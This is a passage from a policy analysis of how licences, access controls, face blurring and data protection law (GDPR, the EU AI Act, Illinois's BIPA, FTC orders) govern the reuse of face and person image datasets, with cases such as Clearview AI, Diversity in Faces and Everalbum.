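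i-CIR's creators also reserve the right to revoke access. They can refuse further downloads, but a Creative Commons licence is irrevocable for users who keep to its terms. Users who break those terms lose their rights automatically, and regain them if they put things right within 30 days of discovering the breach. Running face recognition for a non-commercial purpose is not such a breach.

A court might still enforce a ban that the creators had stated clearly outside the licence, but a user could argue, with some justification, that they had relied on the named licence. Creators can avoid this dispute by writing the ban into the licence and dropping the Creative Commons name. Sony did something like this with its later dataset FHIBE, which has its own terms. Users then have to read an unfamiliar document, which standard licences are meant to avoid.

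### Licences written for machine learning

In 2019 Misha Benjamin and colleagues proposed the Montreal Data License, because common data licences left it unclear whether someone could train a model on the data and sell that model. It lets a dataset's creator decide separately whether users may label the data, redistribute it, test models on it, publish research, use a trained model internally, sell the model's output or sell the model itself. For example, the creator of a face dataset could let companies compare their systems on it without letting them sell a product trained on it.

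The licence options would have settled the online arguments that Peng and colleagues found about models trained on non-commercial data. But the options are divided by stage, from research to commercial use, so they do not distinguish a product that guides a blind user from one that tracks protesters.

Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL, do try to make that distinction. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed them as a way to make responsible use "legally enforceable", and to let both developers and the people who supply data choose which uses to ban. The licence for BLOOM, a language model, prohibits predicting whether a person will commit a crime. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024), McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues compared 77 clauses from seven licences that contain behavioural bans, and found that almost all the licences covered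 discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. They also interviewed four people who had released work under such licences. The interviewees wanted to share their models openly but worried about how others would use them, and one said that writing a licence was beyond the team's expertise.

Most adoption figures come from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. The counts below come from McDuff and colleagues, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) and RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026).

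| Date | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | RAIL models | 209, or 1% of models with a licence |
| January 2023 | RAIL models | 4,035, or 10% |
| January 2024 | RAIL models | 41,700, or 24% |
| April 2025 | All licences written for machine learning, including Meta's Llama licences | 114,797 models (19%) and 8,323 datasets (9%) |
| May 2026 | The OpenRAIL family of RAIL licences | Third most common on models, after Apache and MIT |

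RedMonk also found that almost 70% of about 2.9 million models had no licence. The early growth partly reflects the popularity of Stable Diffusion, an image generator released under a RAIL licence. Developers who adapt it must keep the licence's bans, so many of the 41,700 models may carry bans that someone else chose. Use of the Montreal Data License is harder to track because neither study by Jewitt and colleagues counts it separately.

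Behavioural-use licences are still less common on datasets than on models. This is a serious gap for images of people, because a ban that appears only in a model's licence does not bind someone who trains another model on the same images.

### How the bans get lost

A ban on surveillance can work only if people who later use the dataset, or models trained on it, know about the ban. In their 2026 study, Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 routes from a dataset on Hugging Face, through a model, to an application on GitHub. Among models trained on datasets with a licence written for machine learning, 55.8% also had such a licence. Among applications that used models with such a licence, only 4.2% had one. Permissive licences, which impose few conditions, remained in place from dataset to application 95.1% of the time.

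The loss or replacement of licence terms has been called "license laundering". Wukong100m, a collection of images with captions, forbids commercial use and derivatives, but none of the 89 models trained on it carries the restriction. ImageNet's most used version declares no licence, so its creators have given no permissions, yet 208 of the 243 models trained on it declare a licence of their own.

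The figures concern licence labels, and a changed label is not always a breach. Jewitt and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers may license their own code differently as long as they include the model's original terms, and some of the applications may do that. The 2026 sample also covers only popular models that disclose their training data, and only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face disclose it. Even so, a company that checks only an application's label will not learn that the model inside it came with a ban on surveillance.

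Software could restore some of the missing warnings. In 2025 Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that compares the licences of linked datasets, models and applications. It could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts it found in applications. But the prototype only compares documents, so it cannot detect a police force using a correctly labelled application to track people.

Courts have enforced conditions in open licences. Jewitt and colleagues cite a decision from Milan that treated commercial distribution as copyright infringement after the distributor broke the terms of a software licence. A licensor could try the same argument with a surveillance ban, but would first have to find out about the banned use. There is much more public evidence about how many people adopt these bans than about anyone enforcing them.

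### What three disability organisations chose

In *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) describe an attempt to let the people represented in a dataset decide its terms. They worked with three advocacy organisations for people with visual impairments or dwarfism. Each was preparing 400 photographs of its community so that AI image generators would portray disabled people more accurately. The organisations had reason to be careful, because others have turned pictures of disabled people into jokes and used image generators to invent influencers with Down syndrome who advertise sexual content.

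The researchers interviewed the project lead of each organisation, held a 90-minute class on licensing, and guided each lead through a worksheet. The leads chose between two Creative Commons licences: CC0, which gives up almost all control, and CC BY-SA, which requires credit and sharing on the same terms. They could then add allowed uses, forbidden uses and statements of their values.

All three chose CC BY-SA, because they associated it with community ownership, but their additions differed:

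- A Kenyan organisation for people with visual impairments allowed research, AI training and accessibility work. It forbade surveillance, pornography, defamation and any modification of the images. Many of its members are children, and it did not want their pictures on social media.
- The second organisation was open to a wide range of uses, possibly including commercial ones. It forbade facial recognition, military and police applications, discriminatory profiling and re-identification.
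- An organisation for people with dwarfism excluded the media, for-profit companies and two whole sectors, entertainment and pharmaceuticals. It had long refused to let drug companies use its members' pictures to market treatments, because many members do not want to be "altered".

A standard list of bans would probably not have included the pharmaceutical industry. The choice came from the organisation's own history, which is a good reason to ask the people concerned.

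The legal form is less convincing because CC BY-SA allows anyone to modify a work and use it commercially, which contradicts the added bans on modification and for-profit use. The organisations would face the same problem as i-CIR's creators if they published the result as a Creative Commons licence. The datasets are meant for training image generators, so a ban on modification could also worry developers who need to crop the pictures first.

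The Kenyan project lead asked whether the terms were "just suggestions in the hope" that users would respect them, and whether the organisation or Hugging Face would monitor compliance. The lead from the dwarfism organisation asked who would act if someone misused the pictures. Choksi and colleagues agree that a licence cannot provide monitoring or money for enforcement, and suggest that websites hosting data should log access and handle reports of misuse. Their study covers three organisations and ends once the licences are drafted, so it cannot show whether anyone obeyed them.

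### Approving each user

The lead from the dwarfism organisation also explored whether it could approve each user before they received the data. Gated access makes this possible, and Hugging Face already offers a basic version. Gated access gives the creators a list of recipients to contact if someone withdraws consent, and it keeps out applicants who have a prohibited purpose but are unwilling to lie about it. Requests for MegaFace from Europol and from the Danish and Turkish police are on record because people had to ask for the files.

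If every application for a dataset is approved, the form only records who applied. To restrict use, somebody has to read the applications and reject some. This takes staff time, though perhaps less than creators fear. If each of the roughly 365 papers that used DukeMTMC data in 2020 had required an application that took an hour to check, the work would have filled about nine weeks for one person. The burden on applicants is harder to measure. A student without a well-known supervisor may wait longer or be refused, while a large company can assign staff to the paperwork.

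Approval also does little once a recipient passes the files on. If a creator approves 200 groups and each has a 1% chance of leaking its copy, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. People who never saw the agreement can then download the dataset from a file-sharing site, as happened with MS-Celeb-1M.

### Keeping the files in one place

A creator can prevent most leaks by never handing over the images. In a secure computing arrangement, the data stays on the provider's machines, researchers send in their programs, and the provider checks the results before releasing them. NIST runs its current face recognition tests in a similar way. Companies submit software, and NIST runs it on images they never see and publishes the error rates. The companies can't crop the pictures, add ethnicity labels or merge them with another dataset.

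Letting researchers run programs on images they cannot see is expensive and slows research. A team will struggle to work out why its program failed on some of the images. The arrangement also suits testing much better than training. A trained face recogniser no longer needs the photographs, so the provider would have to control the release of models too.

Secure storage also doesn't give the people pictured a say in how their images are used. NIST's test images include mugshots and photographs from visa applications, and probably few of those people expected to help companies improve their products.

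### Removing the faces

Blurring goes further, because it removes information that some forbidden uses require. It works best when the people are incidental. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2022), Kaiyu Yang and colleagues estimate that 17% of the images in ImageNet's most used version contain a face, although its categories are mostly objects and animals. They blurred those faces and trained models on the result, and accuracy at recognising objects fell by at most one percentage point.

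Blurred faces are useless for some other purposes, such as testing whether face verification works equally well for men and women, or teaching a device to tell a blind user that a friend is smiling.

Blurring faces also protects people less than it seems to. Person re-identification relies mainly on bodies and clothing, so blurring the students' faces in DukeMTMC would have left much of its value for tracking intact. Software misses some faces too. *Instance-Level Composed Image Retrieval* pixelated every face that its detectors found, and estimates from spot checks that fewer than 2% of images still show a face or other identifying detail, which could be up to 15,000 images in a dataset of 750,000. The images came from the web, where the unblurred originals may still be available.

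They also released the scripts they had used to collect images, with filters that block sensitive search terms. The filters are worth having because they will stop a careless user from collecting faces by accident, but anyone who wants faces and can edit the scripts can delete the filters.

### Do restrictions stop only honest researchers?

i-CIR's creators admit that a determined adversary could ignore their terms. Honest researchers, meanwhile, read the licence, fill in the form and wait for an answer, and some give up a useful project because they cannot tell whether the rules permit it. A doctor studying back pain in people with dwarfism would have to do without the organisation's 400 photographs, while someone making cruel pictures could simply take them. On this view, restrictions reduce the good uses of a dataset and leave the bad ones much as they were.

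Many people who misuse data are not determined to do so, and a clear ban can deter them. Huawei, Megvii and SenseTime published research on datasets of people under their own names. Companies like these have lawyers, and they have customers and conference papers to protect. A ban gives an employee a reason to object and a reviewer a reason to reject the paper. It also means the company can't say that nobody told it the use was unwelcome.

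Large companies can also face serious consequences over where their data came from. Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, circulated under a permissive label until a Danish rights organisation forced its withdrawal in 2023. Jewitt and colleagues report that Anthropic settled a lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5 billion, in a deal approved in July 2026. But that case concerned illegal copying, and authors and publishers could afford to pursue it. A small charity trying to enforce a ban on surveillance would have a less tested legal claim and far less money.

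The objection is strongest against a licence used alone, and few supporters of licences now recommend using one that way. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) argues that RAIL licences can express expectations about responsible use but cannot govern later harms on their own. Technical control does more to stop a determined misuser because it can withhold the images, which prevents that person from searching them.

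The burden that controlled access places on honest researchers is easier to justify for some datasets than for others. If a dataset of thousands of named faces leaked, everyone pictured could be identified. Most researchers who only want to compare face recognition systems could submit their software for testing instead of receiving the images. For ORBIT's videos of mugs and keys, the same precautions would slow work on aids for blind people and prevent very little harm.

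## What the law says about reusing images of people

Data protection law applies more widely than licences and access agreements. It can cover someone who found the images on a file-sharing site, and it gives rights to the people pictured. The European Union's general privacy law includes purpose limitation. The United States has no federal equivalent, but some state biometric laws and federal action against companies for unfair or deceptive practices have a similar effect.

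### Purpose limitation in the GDPR

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers personal data, which is information about an identified or identifiable person. A photograph of a recognisable person can be personal data even without a name. Most duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Under Article 5(1)(b), a controller must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not later use it in ways incompatible with those purposes.

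A new purpose can therefore differ from the old one and still be lawful. Article 6(4) lists what a controller must consider when deciding whether the two are compatible:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context of collection, especially the relationship between the controller and the people concerned
- the nature of the data, including whether it is sensitive
- the possible consequences for those people
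- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

The controller can skip the GDPR's compatibility test if the people in the images consent to the new purpose, or if a law permits the use for an aim such as public security. Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)* explains that the article only tests compatibility and does not itself make a use lawful, so the controller also needs a legal basis, such as consent. However, Recital 50, one of the explanatory notes that precede the GDPR's binding articles, suggests that the original legal basis can also cover a compatible use.

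Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR treats further use of personal data for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if the researchers apply the safeguards in Article 89(1), such as using no more data than they need. A shop could rely on this rule to let a university study its security footage. The rule does not cover reusing research data for other purposes, such as giving a university's research footage to a shop.

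It is less clear how purpose limitation applies to scraping. A researcher who downloads a stranger's holiday photograph could argue that this is a new collection with its own purpose, so there is no earlier purpose to respect. Italy's data protection authority took a stricter view in 2022. It found that Clearview AI, a US company that lets police search billions of scraped faces, had breached purpose limitation by using photographs for purposes other than the ones people had posted them for.

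A scraper also needs a legal basis, and since it rarely has consent, it often claims a "legitimate interest". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains the conditions in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. There must be no less intrusive way to pursue it, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it. Regulators can consider the source website's privacy settings and whether people know that their data is online, which is unlikely for someone in the background of a stranger's Flickr picture.

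### When a photograph becomes biometric data

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to biometric data used to identify people. Andrews and colleagues write that images containing faces are biometric data under the GDPR and require the consent of the people pictured. They cite Article 4(11), which defines consent. Article 4(14) defines biometric data more narrowly than they describe it.

PANELFIT's *Biometric data* divides that definition into four criteria. The information must be personal data, result from "specific technical processing", relate to a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, and allow or confirm that person's unique identification. Under Recital 51, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, photographs are biometric data only when someone processes them by technical means that allow unique identification or authentication. In AI Now Institute's *Regulating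 Biometrics*, the legal scholar Els Kindt points out that the definition in effect leaves out raw facial images, whether in a database or on a website.

A folder of portraits is therefore not usually biometric data, but the numbers a face recogniser computes from them to tell people apart usually are. Andrews and colleagues' statement is too broad, and consent is not the only possible legal basis for using ordinary photographs. The statement is more reasonable as advice to the maker of a face recognition dataset, because users will probably run a recogniser on the pictures.

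Under the narrower definition of biometric data, the same photographs are subject to different rules depending on the task. Matching the faces almost certainly creates biometric data, but detecting heads may not. The person who publishes the photographs may have handled only ordinary personal data.

### From a research dataset to a police force

Suppose a European university photographs 500 volunteers to study how ageing affects face recognition, and the consent form mentions only that study. The university trains a model on the pictures and then sells the model to a police force, which will use it to search a watchlist.

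The photography and the training fit the stated purpose. Because the university turns the faces into biometric data, it also needs an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR, such as the volunteers' explicit consent. The sale is harder to justify. If the model still contains personal data about the volunteers, the university must compare the purpose of the sale with the original purpose.

| Factor in Article 6(4) | The sale to the police | Result |
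|---|---|---|
| Link between purposes | Both concern face recognition, but the study was meant to produce knowledge, not find suspects | Weak support at best |
| Context | The volunteers trusted a university and would not expect to help the police | Against |
| Nature of the data | Biometric | Against |
| Consequences | Small for the volunteers, unless they are on the watchlist | Some support |
| Safeguards | The university can delete the photographs and restrict the buyer by contract | Some support |

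The sale is probably incompatible with the purpose the images were collected for, so the university should ask the volunteers for new consent. Another lawyer might weigh the factors differently. The university also makes the first assessment itself, although it stands to gain from the sale.

The fourth factor also leaves out most of the people at risk. It covers consequences for the data subjects, who in this case are the volunteers. The people the police will scan are not in the dataset, so it is unclear whether possible harm to them counts.

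If the model contains no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to the sale. Other EU rules, including a directive on police data and limits on live face recognition, protect the people whom the police scan, but they do not depend on what the volunteers agreed to. The university would need to pass the test before selling the photographs, but it may be free to sell the model the police want.

### Models built from unlawfully processed data

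Much therefore depends on whether a model is anonymous. The EDPB adopted its opinion in December 2024, after Ireland's regulator asked how the GDPR applies to AI models. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model qualifies only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone, using any means they could reasonably be expected to try, could extract personal data about the people in the training set or obtain it by querying the model. Developers must be able to show this with documentation.

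When a developer has used personal data unlawfully, a regulator can impose a fine or a temporary limit on processing. It can also order the developer to erase part or all of the dataset, or even the model. The order must be proportionate, and the regulator can consider whether retraining would fix the problem.

| Who uses the model afterwards | Effect of the earlier breach |
|---|---|
| The developer, and the model still contains personal data | Regulators decide case by case; the breach counts against a later claim of legitimate interest |
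| Another organisation, and the model still contains personal data | That organisation should have checked the source of the data and whether a regulator or court had found a breach |
| Anyone, and the model is anonymous | The breach does not affect the model's later operation, though regulators can still act over its development |

The second row would give a company reason to investigate before buying a recogniser trained on a withdrawn dataset. The company should ask where the images came from, although withdrawal is not a finding that the dataset was illegal. How much checking is expected depends partly on the risk to the people whose data was used to train the model.

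Öztürk and Marcel found that evidence that a particular person was in the training data became weaker as the number of people grew. This does not prove that large recognisers are anonymous, but it suggests that the third row creates a gap. The developers who used the most faces could have the best argument that their models are anonymous, even though those models would be no less able to identify other people.

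The opinion guides regulators and is not a court judgment. It deals with training that had no valid legal basis and does not analyse what should happen when a developer had a legal basis but breached purpose limitation.

### Extending purpose limitation to models

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal, published as a preprint in January 2024 and in a law journal in 2025, would close this gap by attaching the purpose to the model, whether or not the model contains personal data. Under its two main rules, developers could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected, and anyone training a model on an existing dataset would have to prove what those purposes were, even if the dataset was anonymous.

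Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier give several reasons why the GDPR falls short. Anonymized data falls outside the law, so it is no longer tied to its original purpose. Controllers decide for themselves whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose, using criteria that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier consider vague. People often cannot refuse consent in practice, for example when they need insurance. Most importantly, a model can reveal information about people who were never in the training data, and those people cannot control its use by withdrawing consent.

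To enforce the rules, the proposal would require a developer to assess, before training a model, which high-risk uses others might find for it, including unintended ones. If there were any, the developer would have to register the model in a public database and wait for a regulator's decision before publishing it openly. The regulator could instead require hosted access, where the developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets approved users send it data.

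Under these rules, the university could not sell its model to the police, even if the model was anonymous. But the rules would do little to restrict the reuse of a dataset with a broad purpose. DukeMTMC's creators named surveillance as an application, so much of the later research by surveillance companies would probably comply.

The proposal is also unclear about how close a new purpose must be to the original ones. The definition allows only the original purposes, while other passages refer to "compatible" ones. The strict version would prevent an insurer from using a hospital's model to assess customers. It would also prevent doctors from using face datasets to develop software that recognises eye disease, unless medicine was one of the original purposes.

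Enforcement would require good records, which many existing datasets lack. Funta and Kohlenz, in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, note that businesses rarely collect customer data explicitly to train models, but often want to reuse it for that. The proposal is therefore best suited to new datasets with a narrow purpose and consenting participants. For scraped images, a developer may be unable to say what each person's original purpose was.

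### Scraped faces under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems mainly according to their use. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(e) has banned selling or using AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security footage. The ban has no exception for consent or non-commercial licences. It covers the kind of database that Clearview AI built.

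The ban is narrower than a general ban on scraping faces:

- It covers untargeted scraping, so a search for pictures of one named person falls outside it.
- The database must be for facial recognition. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude scraping to train a system that generates pictures of fictional people.
- An AI system must create or expand the database, and a simple download script may not be one.
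- The Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

MS-Celeb-1M would be a difficult case if someone made it today. Its creators searched for particular names, but the list was so long that the search could hardly be called targeted. They intended the images for training and testing, although the labelled faces could also serve as a reference list. The research exemption might protect a university that built something similar, but it would be a weaker defence for a company that then used the collection in a product.

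Article 10 of the EU AI Act comes closer to purpose limitation. It requires developers of high-risk AI systems to manage their training and test data properly, which includes considering where the data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. The Act classes most systems that identify people at a distance as high-risk, but not those that only verify a claimed identity.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier criticised a draft of the AI Act's duty to record why personal data was collected, because it did not require the new purpose to be compatible with the original one. The final wording does not require this either. A developer could record that volunteers posed for a fairness study and then use the pictures to train a police system without breaking Article 10, though doing so might breach the GDPR. The record would still help a regulator investigating a possible breach, because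 it would show the original purpose.

### What applies in December 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the AI Act in July, delaying the high-risk rules but keeping the scraping ban and the wording about original purpose. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the delay covers systems involving biometrics and those used in law enforcement. Developers therefore do not yet have to comply with the duty to consider a face dataset's original purpose, although it is already law.

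| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR purpose limitation and compatibility test | In force, in the original wording |
| AI Act ban on untargeted face scraping | In force since February 2025 |
| AI Act bans on systems that make intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act duty to consider the original purpose of training data | Applies to biometric systems from 2 December 2027 |
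| Changes to the GDPR on AI training and research | Still under negotiation |

The dates for the new bans and the high-risk rules come from AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator.

The omnibus also added Article 4a, which lets developers process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must first show that synthetic or anonymous data would not be enough. They must also restrict reuse, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the storage period ends, whichever comes first. These conditions limit the data to a single purpose more strictly than the GDPR's compatibility test does. A developer therefore could not rely on Article 4a to publish a dataset with sensitive ethnicity labels as a shared benchmark, and would need another legal ground, such as explicit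 consent.

A separate proposal would change the GDPR. The Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the text would allow developers to use personal data to build and run AI on the basis of a legitimate interest, without consent. Many developers already do this, but its legality is disputed. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, so the wording could still change.

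A 2026 working paper from the Council of the EU states that the proposal would also treat reuse for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, without a further test. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects that the European Commission's original proposal combined such a rule with a broad definition of research. Companies could then describe commercial AI development as research and avoid the compatibility test.

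The change to the compatibility rule looks fairly small, because the GDPR already treats research as compatible with the original purpose. The working paper's definition of research matters more. It would require research to be independent, methodical, transparent and in the public interest, which partly answers EDRi's objection. A company developing a police product might still claim to meet those conditions, and regulators would have to decide whether it did. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council would keep the current definition of personal data, so recognisable photographs should remain covered.

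### Illinois and the Diversity in Faces lawsuits

The best-known US law on face data is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA). Before a private company collects a scan of someone's face geometry, it must tell that person in writing why it wants the scan and how long it will keep it, and get a written release. It may not sell the scan. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent breach or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, without proving any other harm. A 2024 amendment limits how often one person can recover damages for repeated scans by the same company.

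BIPA exempts state and local government bodies, so it does not stop Illinois police from using face recognition. It also excludes photographs from its definition of biometric identifiers, but federal judges have held that the law can cover a face scan made from a photograph. Andrews and colleagues warn that even software for hiding faces could create a legal risk, because some programs map facial features before blurring them. They wrote in 2023 that the law applies even if a scan cannot identify anyone. But in 2024 a federal appeals court held in *Zellmer v. Meta* that the law does not cover face signatures that cannot identify people.

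The lawsuits over Diversity in Faces, IBM's fairness dataset of about a million Flickr faces, tested how BIPA applies to research data. Xiang explains that IBM's researchers had no data on race or ethnicity, so they computed skin colour and measurements of the face and skull as indirect indicators of diversity. Those measurements made the dataset more useful for fairness research but also exposed IBM to the claim that it had collected face geometry without permission.

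Two Illinois residents, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, sued IBM in 2020 and then sued Microsoft, Amazon and Google for obtaining the dataset. In the IBM case, a judge allowed most of the claims to proceed because the allegations, if true, could amount to a breach. The judge did not decide whether IBM had committed one.

The plaintiffs alleged that Microsoft, Amazon and Google used the dataset to make their models fairer. Xiang writes that the companies did so, but Microsoft disputed the allegation, saying that the people who downloaded the data had found it unsuitable. In 2022 a federal judge in Washington state ruled for Microsoft and Amazon because the relevant conduct had not taken place mainly in Illinois. The judge did not decide that using Flickr photographs in this way was acceptable. As the rulings show, a state law can have limited reach when a company in one state downloads data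 about people in another.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI's database was meant from the start to identify people, so the dispute was about whether the company could collect the photographs at all. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022 for breaching the GDPR, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024, also for GDPR breaches. Clearview maintains that European law does not apply to it because it does no business there.

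Britain's data protection regulator fined Clearview AI £7.5 million in 2022 for scraping images of people from the internet. A tribunal overturned the fine the following year because it thought the regulator had no jurisdiction over a foreign company that served foreign police forces. In October 2025 a higher tribunal largely reversed that decision and sent the case back.

Clearview settled two cases in the United States without a court finding that it had broken the law. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, it agreed not to sell access to its face database to most private businesses in the country. It also agreed not to serve Illinois police for five years. In March 2025 a judge approved a separate settlement that gave the people affected a claim, then worth about $52 million, to 23% of the company. The claim's value depends on Clearview's success, so the people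 pictured would gain financially if it sold more searches of their faces. The settlements allowed police outside Illinois to remain customers.

### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has required companies to delete models as well as photographs. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, the maker of the photo storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had taken millions of faces from users' photographs, combined some of them with public datasets, and used the results to develop face recognition that it also sold to businesses. It also alleged that Everalbum had promised to delete the photographs of people who closed their accounts, but had kept them.

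Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The settlement required it to delete the photographs from closed accounts, the face data it had extracted without users' express consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photographs. These deletions removed the company's main benefit from the new use.

The FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's face recognition had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, and that staff had followed, searched or accused some of them. Under a 2023 order, Rite Aid agreed to stop using such technology for five years. It also had to delete the images and the models developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same.

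These orders go further than European regulators usually need to under the EDPB's opinion, which treats deleting a model as one option among several. But the FTC has no general rule of purpose limitation to enforce. The Everalbum case depended largely on what the company had told its users. A scraper that has promised nothing to the people pictured is harder to accuse of deceiving them, although the FTC can also act against unfair practices.

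### The lawsuit against Meta

*Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses* (Kimery, September 2026) describes a new lawsuit with some similarities to the Everalbum case. The lawsuit accuses Meta of extracting biometric information from Facebook and Instagram photographs for a face recognition system intended for its glasses. No court has found that Meta did this. Wired found face recognition code in Meta's app, but the code does not show which photographs, if any, Meta used for training.

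If the allegation is true, Meta took pictures that people had shared with friends or followers and used them to build a system that could identify strangers. Meta would struggle to argue that these purposes are compatible under the GDPR. A US court would instead look at the relevant state law, what Meta told its users and what they agreed to.

Photographs on Facebook and Instagram also show people who have no account and never accepted Meta's terms. The plaintiff in *Zellmer* was one of them, and he lost because the court concluded that Meta's face signatures could not identify him. Meta would find it harder to argue the same about a wearable device designed to tell its wearer who is in the room.
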